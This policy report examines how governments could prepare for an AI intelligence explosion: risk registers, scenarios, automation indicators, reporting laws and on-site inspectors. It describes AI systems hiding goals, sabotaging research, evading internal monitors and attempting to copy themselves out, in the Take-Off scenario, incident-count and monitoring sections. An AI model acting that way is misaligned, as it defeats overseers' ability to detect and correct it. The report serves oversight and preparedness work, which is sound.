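Loss of control was the hardest case. Some of its scenarios required 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, with no substitutes. If a government had an independent 90% chance of having each one in working order, it would have all 12 only 28% of the time. Preparation also mattered more for loss of control and concentration of power, where the gaps between what a response would need and what a government could improvise were 62% and 57%, than for biological threats (38%) and cyber threats (36%).

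This partly conflicts with the advice to fix coordination first. If a response fails when any of its 12 parts is missing, a government that has fixed only coordination, the cheapest part, is no safer from loss of control than before. Coordination would still help in other crises, and somebody has to organise work on the other 11 parts.

Coordination may also have been ranked too high because the raters judged each capability as if whatever it hands work to were already in place. Coordination hands work to almost everything else, so its score may depend on teams and powers that governments don't have.

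Only the loss-of-control scenarios vary whether AI has improved itself, so the pilot can't show how an intelligence explosion would change a biological or cyber crisis. A different team would also have chosen other axes and might have got different rankings. Weighting every scenario equally doesn't remove the effect of these choices, because the kinds of crisis with more scenarios still influence the rankings more.

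Mengesha and colleagues treat the specific rankings as tentative and present the pilot as a demonstration. The ratings are informed guesses where no state has ever acted, and a full set would take thousands of expert judgements. The method covers what governments need, but it doesn't assess what any particular government already has or when it should invest. At this stage, it is more useful for organising an argument than for choosing specific investments.

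### The case for resilience without an explosion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming but still want governments to prepare. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they reject cost-benefit calculations that rely on the probability of an AI catastrophe. Insurers can price the risk of car accidents from records of millions of them, but for an AI catastrophe there are no comparable events and no accurate model. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

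This leads them to favour resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage, whatever form it takes. They describe three kinds of policy as no-regret: protecting democratic institutions such as a free press, building expertise and trust, and setting up direct defences such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. They also favour competition, open models and several regulators rather than one, but admit that these measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

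*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, argues mainly against nonproliferation, or limiting who can have powerful AI. Nonproliferation might help against a superintelligent system, but it would also concentrate power and leave society dependent on a single barrier. The paper uses computer security as a precedent. When worms began to spread across the internet, people responded with better software, automated testing and rewards for reporting flaws rather than by restricting computers. Tools that find flaws far faster than any person were freely available and became a core part of defence.

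Kapoor and Narayanan concede that this was a rough transition, in which teenagers could bring down major websites. They also suggest that governments neglect resilience because it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a company.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restrictions gain only a few months, because openly available models are at most that far behind the best ones. This is persuasive at today's pace, but if AI progress became ten times faster, even a few months' lead would be large. Their case against restrictions is therefore weakest in the future they consider least plausible, while much of their case for resilience still holds there.

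People with other expectations about AI have reached similar conclusions. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, considers futures between abundance and catastrophe, in which AI accidents are common and damaging. He argues that a country that handles them well could overtake one that developed advanced AI first. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's premise but accepts that their policies may be right, because defences must keep up with attackers. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, and to keep its options open. This agreement is a good sign, though people who agree on the need for resilience may still disagree about how much to spend on it.

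### Are no-regret measures really free?

Lists of no-regret preparations often include incident reporting, cyber defence, biological defence, technical staff and named lead agencies. All of these take money or time that could be spent elsewhere, which is why flood planners often speak of "low-regret" measures instead.

A government can easily require incident reporting, but doing so can give false comfort. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that the European duty to report has important limits and that serious incidents could go unreported. It cites two incidents that came to light after the Hugging Face break-in, one involving RubyGems, a library of shared code, and the other an Australian government health portal. A company that must report what it finds also has a reason not to look too hard. Mengesha and colleagues note that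 reporting laws presuppose an official who can trace the cause and contain the damage. Without such an official, the reports serve mostly as a record for a later inquiry.

Cyber defence is the strongest candidate for a preparation that makes sense however fast AI advances, because hospitals, schools and power grids already face attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan want AI-assisted testing for these organisations, which can rarely afford it. The same tools could also help attackers, and a small hospital may have nobody to fix the flaws that testing finds. A programme that pays for testing but not repairs could therefore make matters worse.

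For biological defence, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help against any engineered disease, whether or not it was made with AI. Screening slows down some legitimate research, and the companies that screen orders need a way to resolve doubtful ones. Kapoor and Narayanan also suggest having trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in the safeguards. This is useful but carries some risk, because a successful attempt leaves behind instructions that someone could steal. Stockpiles need money every year, as California's neglected masks and ventilators showed.

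Technical staff would be useful in almost any future, even if AI progress stopped, because governments would still buy and regulate AI. Besides paying salaries, governments would be hiring from a small pool of skilled people, and some of those they hire would otherwise have worked on safety at a frontier developer. Their knowledge also goes out of date quickly, so a team that loses access to the newest models could give confident advice based on old ones.

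Naming a lead agency takes almost no effort, but a bad choice can be worse than none. Mengesha and colleagues propose a lead agency for each class of crisis, yet the players in RAND's war game did not know at first whether they were facing China or a rogue AI. Officials in that position could spend the first day arguing about which class of crisis it is, so someone needs the authority to act before anyone knows. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that a single powerful regulator can fail or fall under the influence of the companies it oversees.

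None of this means the five measures are a bad idea. Cyber defence and technical staff look worthwhile under almost any assumptions. The value of incident reporting and lead agencies depends much more on the people and powers a government has to back them.

### What cheap measures can crowd out

The more serious objection to no-regret measures is that they can replace preparations that make sense only if AI accelerates quickly, such as a tested way to shut down data centres or a reserve of secure computers to keep essential services running. These preparations are expensive and will look foolish if AI doesn't accelerate quickly, so a committee that wants agreement will drop them first.

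Preparations can compete for money, as when terrorism crowded out natural disasters in American preparedness budgets after September 11. They can also compete for attention, because a legislature that has just passed an incident reporting law can tell voters it has dealt with AI and may not return to the subject for years. In the invented table, choosing the reporting scheme over the shutdown system gains 12 if nothing happens but loses 56 in the fast future.

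One argument for starting with cheap measures is that more expensive ones often depend on them. A government without technical staff, for example, could not run a shutdown system safely or know when to use it. This is a good argument for the order, but it assumes that governments will go on to take the later measures.

In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, containing computing power, models, deployments and infrastructure was the only family of rated capabilities needed in existential scenarios but not in global catastrophes. If a fuller study confirmed that so few capabilities belong in this group, a government could give them their own budget and official. That could keep these costly measures from being dropped in favor of ones that are useful more often.

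These measures would also worry Narayanan and Kapoor most, because a government can abuse the power to switch off AI. Their objection and the cost are both reasons to start with the design, the draft law and a trial at a single data centre. A trial would show how long a shutdown takes and which hospitals or banks lose service. Making the draft public would let opponents criticise the safeguards before anyone holds the power.

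## Do national risk registers and foresight units cover advanced AI?

Governments rarely fund expensive preparations for a danger until they have officially recognised it. Many recognise dangers through a risk register, a list of serious risks that officials usually rank by likelihood and impact. Foresight units describe possible futures, and other departments work out what to do about them.

In 2026, Britain's foresight office published a scenario in which automated AI research sets off an intelligence explosion by 2029. A new edition of the country's national risk register, published a month later, still treated AI as a slow, long-term problem.

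### How Britain compiles its register

The full version, the National Security Risk Assessment, is classified. The government publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register, most recently on July 14, 2026, with 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) and the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) describe the process:

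1. Officials consult experts inside and outside government about which risks to include. Each risk has a lead department, usually the one that handles the subject day to day.
2. The department writes a reasonable worst-case scenario. For river flooding, this is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity for several weeks.
3. It estimates the chance of that scenario over the next five years, or over two years for malicious risks such as terrorism, because those change faster. There are five bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%.
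4. It scores the impact from 1 to 5, looking at seven kinds of harm, such as deaths and economic cost.
5. Panels of experts with independent chairs challenge the results.

Officials then place the risks on a grid. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen has the highest impact score and a likelihood of 5–25%. A national power outage has the same impact score but is much less likely. Under an older version of the method, risks in the red part of the grid would probably need their own plans, while general plans could deal with the consequences of many other risks.

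### Where a new kind of risk drops out

A method paper published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) contains that older version and the tests a risk had to pass. Suppose a department had proposed a scenario in which an AI model escapes its developer's control and spreads through rented computers.

The time limit might have ruled it out, because the paper required a credible possibility of the event within two years. Mengesha and colleagues still criticise the register for its two-year horizon, but that horizon now applies only to malicious risks. An unintended loss of control would presumably be assessed over five years, which from July 2026 runs to 2031, while an AI-assisted attempt to seize power would be assessed over only two.

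An event also had to meet a minimum likelihood, generally a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in the next year. Mengesha and colleagues count this among the rules that exclude advanced AI. But the threshold is very low, and they acknowledge that some forecasts put AI risks well above it.

The bigger obstacle was the paper's request for evidence of each risk's likelihood. Officials could set a risk aside if they had too little evidence to assess it. Long records help them estimate the likelihood of floods, but no AI catastrophe has happened. Suppose experts' estimates of the annual chance ranged from 0.01% to 5%. The chance over five years would then be 0.05% to 23%, spanning the lowest band to the second highest, so a department could defend almost any score or wait for better evidence.

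Under the paper's criteria, an attack could also qualify if there was credible evidence that someone had the intent and capability to carry it out and that the country was vulnerable. An escaped model with no human attacker behind it doesn't fit that test well.

The evidence has improved since then. In September 2026 the AI minister told Parliament about several incidents that summer in which AI agents had taken consequential actions their operators did not intend (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute had all reported cases. These incidents make a loss of control easier to describe and harder to dismiss, but a handful of smaller incidents can't establish how often a catastrophe would happen.

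Officials could also drop a risk from the register because its impact resembled that of a more likely one. For example, they could decide that the entry for power outages already covered an AI system that might black out the country. This makes sense for backup generators, which work whatever caused the blackout, but it doesn't help anyone find and stop the AI system.

Even when a register includes a risk, it represents that risk mainly by one worst-case scenario. An escaped AI model and a sudden wave of layoffs would need different responses from different departments, so a single AI scenario could leave out most of the problem, as the influenza scenario did for pandemics. The older assessment also scored only single events. The 2026 register improves on this with eight linked scenarios, but an intelligence explosion could cause combinations of events that nobody has linked yet.

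The public register may go out of date before the government replaces it. The last two editions came out 18 months apart. According to Narayan's statement, the AI Security Institute found that the length of cyber tasks AI models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, the length would increase about twelvefold in 18 months. Officials update the classified assessment on a rolling basis, so they may have a more current picture than the public.

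### How the government has answered its critics

The British government has known about several of these weaknesses for years. David Blagden's article *The Flawed Promise of National Security Risk Assessment* (2018) drew nine lessons from the British approach. *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a report by a House of Lords committee on risk planning, criticised the two-year horizon, which the government later extended to five years for non-malicious risks.

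The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the method and set out seven principles in 2023. The review's recurring themes included exploring uncertainty and being open about assumptions. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience wanted the register to cover how quickly a risk would develop, what already reduces it, and which team is accountable. Of these, speed matters most for AI, because two risks with the same likelihood and impact need very different preparation if one gives a year's warning and the other a week's.

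Hallett recommended in 2024 that the government stop relying on single worst-case scenarios. The Cabinet Office is now reviewing the method, partly to consider several scenarios for a risk, and plans to apply the results from 2027. The government has therefore accepted much of the criticism, but it has taken six years from the Lords report to make a change that may still be incomplete.

### What the British system does with AI

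Officials divide risks into acute risks, which are events that need an emergency response, and chronic risks, which do damage gradually. In 2023 the Cabinet Office kept chronic risks out of the main list to make the register easier for emergency planners to use, and promised a separate process for chronic risks.

This led to the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025. It covers 26 risks, including climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the "impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence". The analysis describes the current state of each risk and how it might develop, on the grounds that probabilities are less useful for problems that affect a whole system and never really end. Its examples of ways to reduce the risks are not necessarily government policy. The next edition is due before the end of this Parliament, which could last until 2029.

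In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next national risk register would include loss-of-control scenarios. The minister responsible, Jarvis (2026), replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the science department's own AI risk register included such scenarios. He did not say whether the next national register would. The science department was therefore tracking the risk, but outside the government's main system for emergency planning.

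Another question asked what mechanisms coordinated preparations across government for a loss of control over AI. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered by describing research, including a project that will distribute up to £27 million for work on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. He named no coordinating body. In a separate answer the same day, he said the government was preparing for the possibility of "very rapid progress" in AI.

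The July 2026 register added several technological risks, including cyberattacks on data centres, water companies and police systems, and a digital failure like the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the attack on water companies has a likelihood of 5–25% and could kill up to 200 people. None of the additions the government has highlighted involves losing control of AI.

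The guide to the register still cites AI as an example of a chronic risk, noting that it can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. The guide requires departments to show how chronic risks could worsen the emergencies they are responsible for. This is a reasonable way to handle AI as a tool for criminals or hostile states, but no department has to write a scenario in which the AI system itself is the emergency.

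Ministers have since described AI risk in stronger terms than the register does. On November 30, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reported Andy Burnham's call for countries to agree urgently that humans must always keep control of AI. On November 18, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) concluded that the most capable models were advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks.

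Some arguments favour leaving AI classed only as a chronic risk. Much of the harm it might do, such as a gradual loss of jobs, is chronic. The government also prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, like a loss of water or power, and those preparations would help whatever the cause. And a place on the register guarantees little, since pandemic influenza was near the top for years. But AI could have both a chronic entry and an acute one, just as climate change is a chronic risk while heatwaves and floods have acute entries.

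### What an acute entry would change

An acute entry matters mostly because officials turn the worst-case scenarios into planning assumptions, which describe the scale of the problems the country should be ready for. The National Capabilities Assessment then compares those assumptions with what the government can do.

The 2026 assessment covered 23 response capabilities. For the first time, a dedicated team supported by the Government Office for Science red-teamed it. The Cabinet Office reports that it is now dealing with the systemic problems this exposed. The assessment is internal, so outsiders can't tell what those problems are or how serious they are.

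A parallel assessment of local areas shows the kinds of things officials look at, including evacuation and shelter, fuel shortages, excess deaths, flooding, cyber incidents and animal disease. Many of these preparations would be useful in an AI emergency, but none involves tracing a model or getting a data centre to stop a job.

Mengesha and colleagues regard the national assessment as proof that a government can already match scenarios to response capabilities on a large scale, and think doing the same for AI would take little new machinery. They seem right about the procedure, but the assessment tests the government against scenarios it has already adopted, so even a very good red team could miss a danger that has no acute scenario. The Cabinet Office has also promised independent panels to examine preparations for the largest emergencies, and it ran a pilot in December 2025. Those panels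 could ask about AI, but they too are meant to start from the risks in the classified assessment.

### Five versions of 2030

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) starts from six uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people use it, how many jobs it replaces, and how well countries cooperate. It scores each from 1 to 5 and combines the scores into five consistent scenarios, which don't have to meet a likelihood threshold.

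They adapted the method from an earlier set, made in 2023 with more than 70 experts. That set had five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gives 32 combinations. Removing the implausible ones left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

| World | What AI can do by 2030 | A major problem |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | A fall in AI investments temporarily slows the economy |
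| Open Frontier | The same | Freely available models help attackers more than defenders |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Countries can't easily verify that others follow shared safety standards |
| Transformation Economy | The same | Unemployment reaches recession levels while profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI systems with hidden goals control critical systems |

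Take-Off is the only scenario with a full intelligence explosion. In it, automated research leads to rapid self-improvement, and decades of scientific advances happen in a few years. The United States and China are in an arms race and neglect safety. The leading AI system hides its goals, sabotages work that might limit its freedom, and appears to have tried to copy itself to an outside server. The incidents look minor or isolated, and each fix seems to work.

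A department can use the five scenarios to test a policy. Officials who run unemployment benefits, for example, might find that their system copes in Slow Burn but not in Transformation Economy, where only half of displaced workers find new jobs and tax revenue falls. The scenarios assume that the British government does not intervene, so that officials can add a policy and consider what it would change.

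The scenarios are less useful for deciding how much to spend, because they were deliberately written without likelihoods. They also mostly describe the world in 2030, with little about the months leading up to it. An emergency planner would want to know which signs appear first, who sees them and how long the government then has to respond. In Take-Off, close allies get limited access to the best American systems several months late, so British officials might have to act before they could test the systems that worried them.

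Scenarios also go out of date. The government did not publish the 2023 scenarios until April 2025. According to METR figures cited in the new edition, the length of software tasks that AI could complete about half the time rose 180-fold, from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

Mengesha and colleagues object that the scenarios describe possible worlds but not what a government would need to be able to do in them. In a first attempt to connect the scenarios to those capabilities, they found that each crisis in their library could occur in at least two of the five scenarios. Most fitted Take-Off better than Slow Burn, so the overlap doesn't show that the crises are equally relevant if progress slows.

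### Singapore, Finland and the United States

Other countries have more permanent foresight units. Singapore began a programme to scan for emerging risks after the SARS outbreak of 2003, and set up its Centre for Strategic Futures in 2009. The centre is now part of the Prime Minister's Office, which puts it close to the people who set priorities but may make it hard for the centre to criticise ministers in public.

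Finland assigned foresight to a parliamentary committee, the Committee for the Future. It began as a temporary body in 1993, during a severe recession, and became permanent in 2000. Once in each parliamentary term, the government submits a report on the country's long-term future, and the committee responds. This obliges ministers to discuss problems they might prefer to leave to their successors. The committee mainly debates and investigates, and it doesn't run emergency services or maintain response capabilities.

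The United States has the broadest legal requirement of the three. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the Department of Homeland Security to assess threats to human civilisation over the next 30 years, including very unlikely ones. RAND carried out the assessment, and its *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) covered AI along with nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. But the law requires a new report only every ten years, which is far too slow for AI.

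### Does foresight change decisions?

There is only weak evidence that any of this changes what governments do. The Government Office for Science reports that departments have used its earlier scenarios widely and regularly ask for them. That shows demand for the scenarios, but a department can use them in a workshop without changing its policy.

The best-known quantitative evidence on foresight comes from business. René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum (2018) assessed how well companies' foresight matched their needs, then looked at their results seven years later. The well-prepared firms were 33% more profitable than average. But good managers might be better at both foresight and making money, so the study can't show how much of the difference foresight caused. Governments are even harder to study, because they have no equivalent of profit and successful preparation may leave nothing to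 observe.

A more practical test is whether a scenario leads the government to assign a named official, set a budget or change a plan. Britain could try this without waiting for the new risk assessment method or settling how likely an intelligence explosion is. The Cabinet Office could add a month-by-month timeline to Take-Off and have its red team check the 23 response capabilities against the scenario.

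## Can governments build the technical capacity to see what is happening?

A month-by-month timeline helps officials only if they can tell where they are on it. That would be hard in an intelligence explosion, because the explosion would probably begin inside a frontier developer, with models that nobody outside the company can use.

### Why the early stages would be hard to see

A company can use a new model for research sooner than it can sell it, because selling it requires adding safeguards and finding enough computers to serve customers. Chan and colleagues therefore expect companies to use new models internally first, and warn that research could become largely automated without outsiders knowing. A company might also delay a release because chips that serve customers can't be used for research.

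A software-driven explosion might also leave few physical signs. It could run on chips the developer already owns, so satellite photographs and electricity bills might look much the same as before. Outsiders can estimate a company's headcount from LinkedIn and its computing budget from public accounts, but neither would show what the models are doing.

To notice an intelligence explosion in time, a government would need technical capacity, which means access to AI companies' unreleased models and internal records, staff who can interpret them, secure computers to work on, and the legal power to compel access if a company refuses.

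### Which indicators to watch

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI research has been automated and whether people can still oversee it. Four are most directly relevant to an intelligence explosion.

One indicator is the share of research that AI does, which Anthropic's index put at 26% in August. Another way to measure it would be to use software to record how researchers spend their days. A shift from writing code to checking code written by AI would be strong evidence of automation. Surveys of staff are cheaper, but people misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

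Even an accurate figure for the share of work done by AI can mislead. Suppose AI does 95% of the work, but progress is limited by how quickly people decide which experiments are worth running. Automating that last task would raise the figure by only five percentage points, yet it could speed up progress enormously. Officials waiting for a large jump in the figure would miss the most important change.

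The efficiency gains indicator tracks the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a test. Chan and colleagues use a trend in which the computing power needed to train a model halves every four and a half months because of software improvements, which is a fall of about 37% in three months. If progress were twice as fast, the fall would be about 60%. Quarterly figures would show the difference, but the yearly figure that Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest could show it many months late.

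Measuring efficiency shows how much progress has been made, but not what caused it. Some methods work better at larger scales. In one comparison, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, and 26 times as efficient when researchers used 30 times as much computing power. A company that only trained bigger models could therefore seem to have had a research breakthrough. The measure also misses new abilities, because it tracks the computing power needed to reach a given score, not the best score anyone can reach.

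If AI takes over researchers' work, developers should spend a growing share of their research budgets on computing rather than staff. Companies already have these figures, but the share can also rise for other reasons. A developer that spends $1 billion on staff and $4 billion on computing has a computing share of 80%. If it then spends another $5 billion on one large training run, the share rises to 90% with no extra automation.

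Splitting the computing further, into training, experiments, serving customers and running AI systems that do research, would reveal more. A shift toward running AI systems that do research would be a warning sign, especially if this use grew faster than the computing that serves customers. The breakdown would also help economists estimate r, the returns to research effort. But it is among the most commercially sensitive information a developer has, and in 2024 many companies stopped disclosing even the computing used for initial training.

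**Incidents in internal use.** Companies would count the times an AI system tried to subvert their research, for example by sabotaging an experiment or hiding what it had done, and record how serious each attempt was. More incidents would mean the systems need closer oversight. But the count may include cases where a model only misunderstood its instructions, and it may miss sabotage by models capable enough to hide it.

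Better monitoring also raises the number of sabotage incidents a company logs. The company can correct for this by instructing a model to attempt sabotage in controlled tests and measuring how often its monitors catch it. Suppose the monitors catch 40% of these planted attempts one year and the company logs 20 real incidents, which suggests that about 50 took place. The next year they catch 80% and the company logs 32, which suggests about 40. Logged incidents rose by 60% even though the actual number probably fell. This correction works only if real attempts are as easy to catch as planted ones, and they may not be.

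Several of the other measures would help officials interpret these four:

- The number of researchers might fall as AI replaces them. But it could also rise until just before full automation, because AI makes the remaining human work more valuable.
- Lists of what AI systems may do without human approval, such as starting a training run, show how much a company trusts them. Staff may grant exceptions, or approve requests without reading them.
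- Surveys after major decisions could record whether AI proposed the options or made the recommendation. Staff might play down its part to protect their reputations.
- The rate of defects in AI-generated work shows whether human review is keeping up, but only for defects that somebody eventually finds.

Officials can learn more from several measures together than from any one alone. For example, they have good reason to worry if a company relies on AI for more of its major decisions while defects in AI-generated work are rising.

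Most of these measures detect automation only after it has happened. Benchmarks give earlier warning, but they don't show how close a company is to automating its real research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues also acknowledge that companies would collect most of the data themselves and might understate automation to avoid government intervention. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps of industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they could hide an intelligence explosion that starts at a single company.

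The companies also disagree about what to look for. In March 2026, Anthropic's threshold for automated research was compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. OpenAI's "High" threshold was a model that helped each of its researchers as much as a strong mid-career engineer would as an assistant. A government that wants to compare companies will have to choose its own definitions. Chan and colleagues admit that nobody has yet precisely defined the start of an intelligence explosion.

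### What companies already have to report

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, deals with internal use more directly than most laws. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from using their models internally, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

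SB 53 leaves the content of these assessments largely to the company. Its definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls counts if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. If a model escaped without hurting anyone, the company could argue that it didn't have to report it. The reports go to an agency that mainly handles fires, floods and earthquakes, so California would need to hire people who can understand them.

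New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law closely, and the amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The main differences are a general 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with California's 15 days, and a new office in the state's financial regulator that will publish annual reports. New York's version is more promising because a specialised office could learn to compare companies over time, but it doesn't require developers to report how much of their research is done by AI.

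The European Union has stronger powers, but its rules leave a bigger gap in coverage. The AI Act applies mainly to models that a company puts on the European market. It excludes research and testing before that point, and its preamble exempts a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, provided these processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Lawyers could argue either way about whether this exemption covers a model used to build the company's next product.

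A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 operations in training, so officials may learn that a model exists before its release. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree to assess serious risks throughout a model's life, and the abilities they should consider include automating AI research. But their full report is due only when the model goes on the market, by which time it may have been doing research for months. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand information and evaluate models itself.

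Chan and colleagues conclude that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover internal research or don't specify which indicators to report. A developer could comply with all three laws without telling any government how it divides its research computing. Chan and colleagues would impose the strictest rules on companies whose systems are best at AI research. Research ability is a better basis for the rules than the size of a training run, since a smaller model could be very good at research.

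### A British institute and an American centre

Even full reports would be of little use without people who can check them. Britain and the United States each have a government body that tests frontier models, but the two bodies are now in very different condition.

| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISSI, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | £66 million | $10 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical specialists | Small, with recent departures and an acting director |
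| Access to models | Voluntary, sometimes before release | Voluntary, sometimes before release |
| Power to compel access | None | None |
| Place in government | Part of the science department, which also promotes the AI industry | Part of the Commerce Department, with informal reporting to the White House |
| Publication | Continues | Stopped in 2026 |

The British institute can measure how well AI models attack computer networks. Its report of December 1, 2026 describes tests in which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra attacked the institute's hardest simulated company network, which had no deliberately planted weakness. Both models took over the network unaided in every completed run, and the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, never succeeded. In April, a model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network for the first time.

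The test was easier than a real attack would be. Nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But the institute can repeat the test on successive models and see when an ability improves sharply, without relying on the companies' descriptions. Repeated testing would also be a good way to track the models' research skills.

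It is much harder for the institute to see how OpenAI uses such models day to day, because it would need internal records as well as a model to test, and it has no legal right to either. The institute also faces a built-in tension, because its parent department has signed cooperation agreements with several frontier developers and wants them to invest in Britain.

The American body, formerly CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name matches an executive order, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), to replace the term "artificial intelligence". ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has filled in since. In August, Congress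 began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think a closer connection could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and if the centre were still publishing, outsiders could more easily tell whether they had.

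CAISI's $10 million budget is a problem whoever is in charge. If the centre spent it all on staff, at $250,000 each including overheads, it could afford 40 people and no computing. That is far from the well-funded lead agency that CNAS proposed. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The request may reflect concern about safety, though a company might also prefer one friendly federal tester to several demanding states.

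### The American task force

On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The report is therefore due around February 1, 2027.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Its members also include the vice president and the secretaries of defence and the Treasury. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, and will consult AI companies, public interest groups, religious organisations and others.

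The task force's members have the authority to fix several of CAISSI's problems. Clayton oversees agencies that could help protect secret data, and another member, Scott Kupor, runs the office that sets federal hiring rules. But cabinet members can't test models themselves, and a single report will go out of date as models change. The task force will increase technical capacity only if it leads to a permanent team with money and access. The administration hasn't explained how it will monitor the voluntary safety accord that AI companies signed in September, and CAISSI is the obvious body to do it.

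### Inspectors who work on site

Chan and colleagues want inspectors inside AI companies, who could come from government or from accredited private auditors. Two American regulators already station people on site in other industries.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. They can go anywhere in the plant without notice, watch the operators and read maintenance records. They work for the commission, which generally moves them after seven years at most so that they don't grow too close to the plant's staff. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps teams of examiners at the largest national banks. They can see any of a bank's books and question its officers under oath, and the agency can order the bank to change its practices.

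Inspectors can miss problems even when they work on site. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid. Only a thin steel lining held back the pressurised water, and the resident inspectors had missed the damage for years. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades made in London, although about 65 federal examiners worked at the bank. Senate investigators found that the bank had left information about the trades out of its regular reports to the regulator.

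AI companies have started to accept something similar. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access like that of its own employees and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

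This kind of access can reveal things that no outside test would. Two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to evade it. They also found that when the test began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every such run for its most capable models.

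These evaluators work much like resident inspectors day to day, but they have little of an inspector's authority. The company invited them, and no law stops it from making them leave. They can't order it to produce a document or stop a training run. Governments learn only what the evaluators are free to share, and the redacted passages may be the ones that matter most, as METR found with its October assessment of Anthropic.

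Congress could fix much of this by giving accredited evaluators a legal right of access and requiring them to send their full reports to a government body in confidence. That body would still need enough experts to understand the reports. A government could also place its own staff with the private evaluators, who already know the companies' systems, rather than wait until it can build an inspectorate.

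### Hiring, clearances and independence

The US government's main pay scale tops out just under $200,000, while frontier developers often pay experienced researchers several times as much. Britain's AI Security Institute offers up to about £145,000 and has still recruited from leading companies, so some people will accept less money for public service and early access to new models. Congress lets one bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, set its own salaries and fund them with fees from banks. An AI regulator could do the same, but with so few frontier developers, it would depend on each one for a large part of its income.

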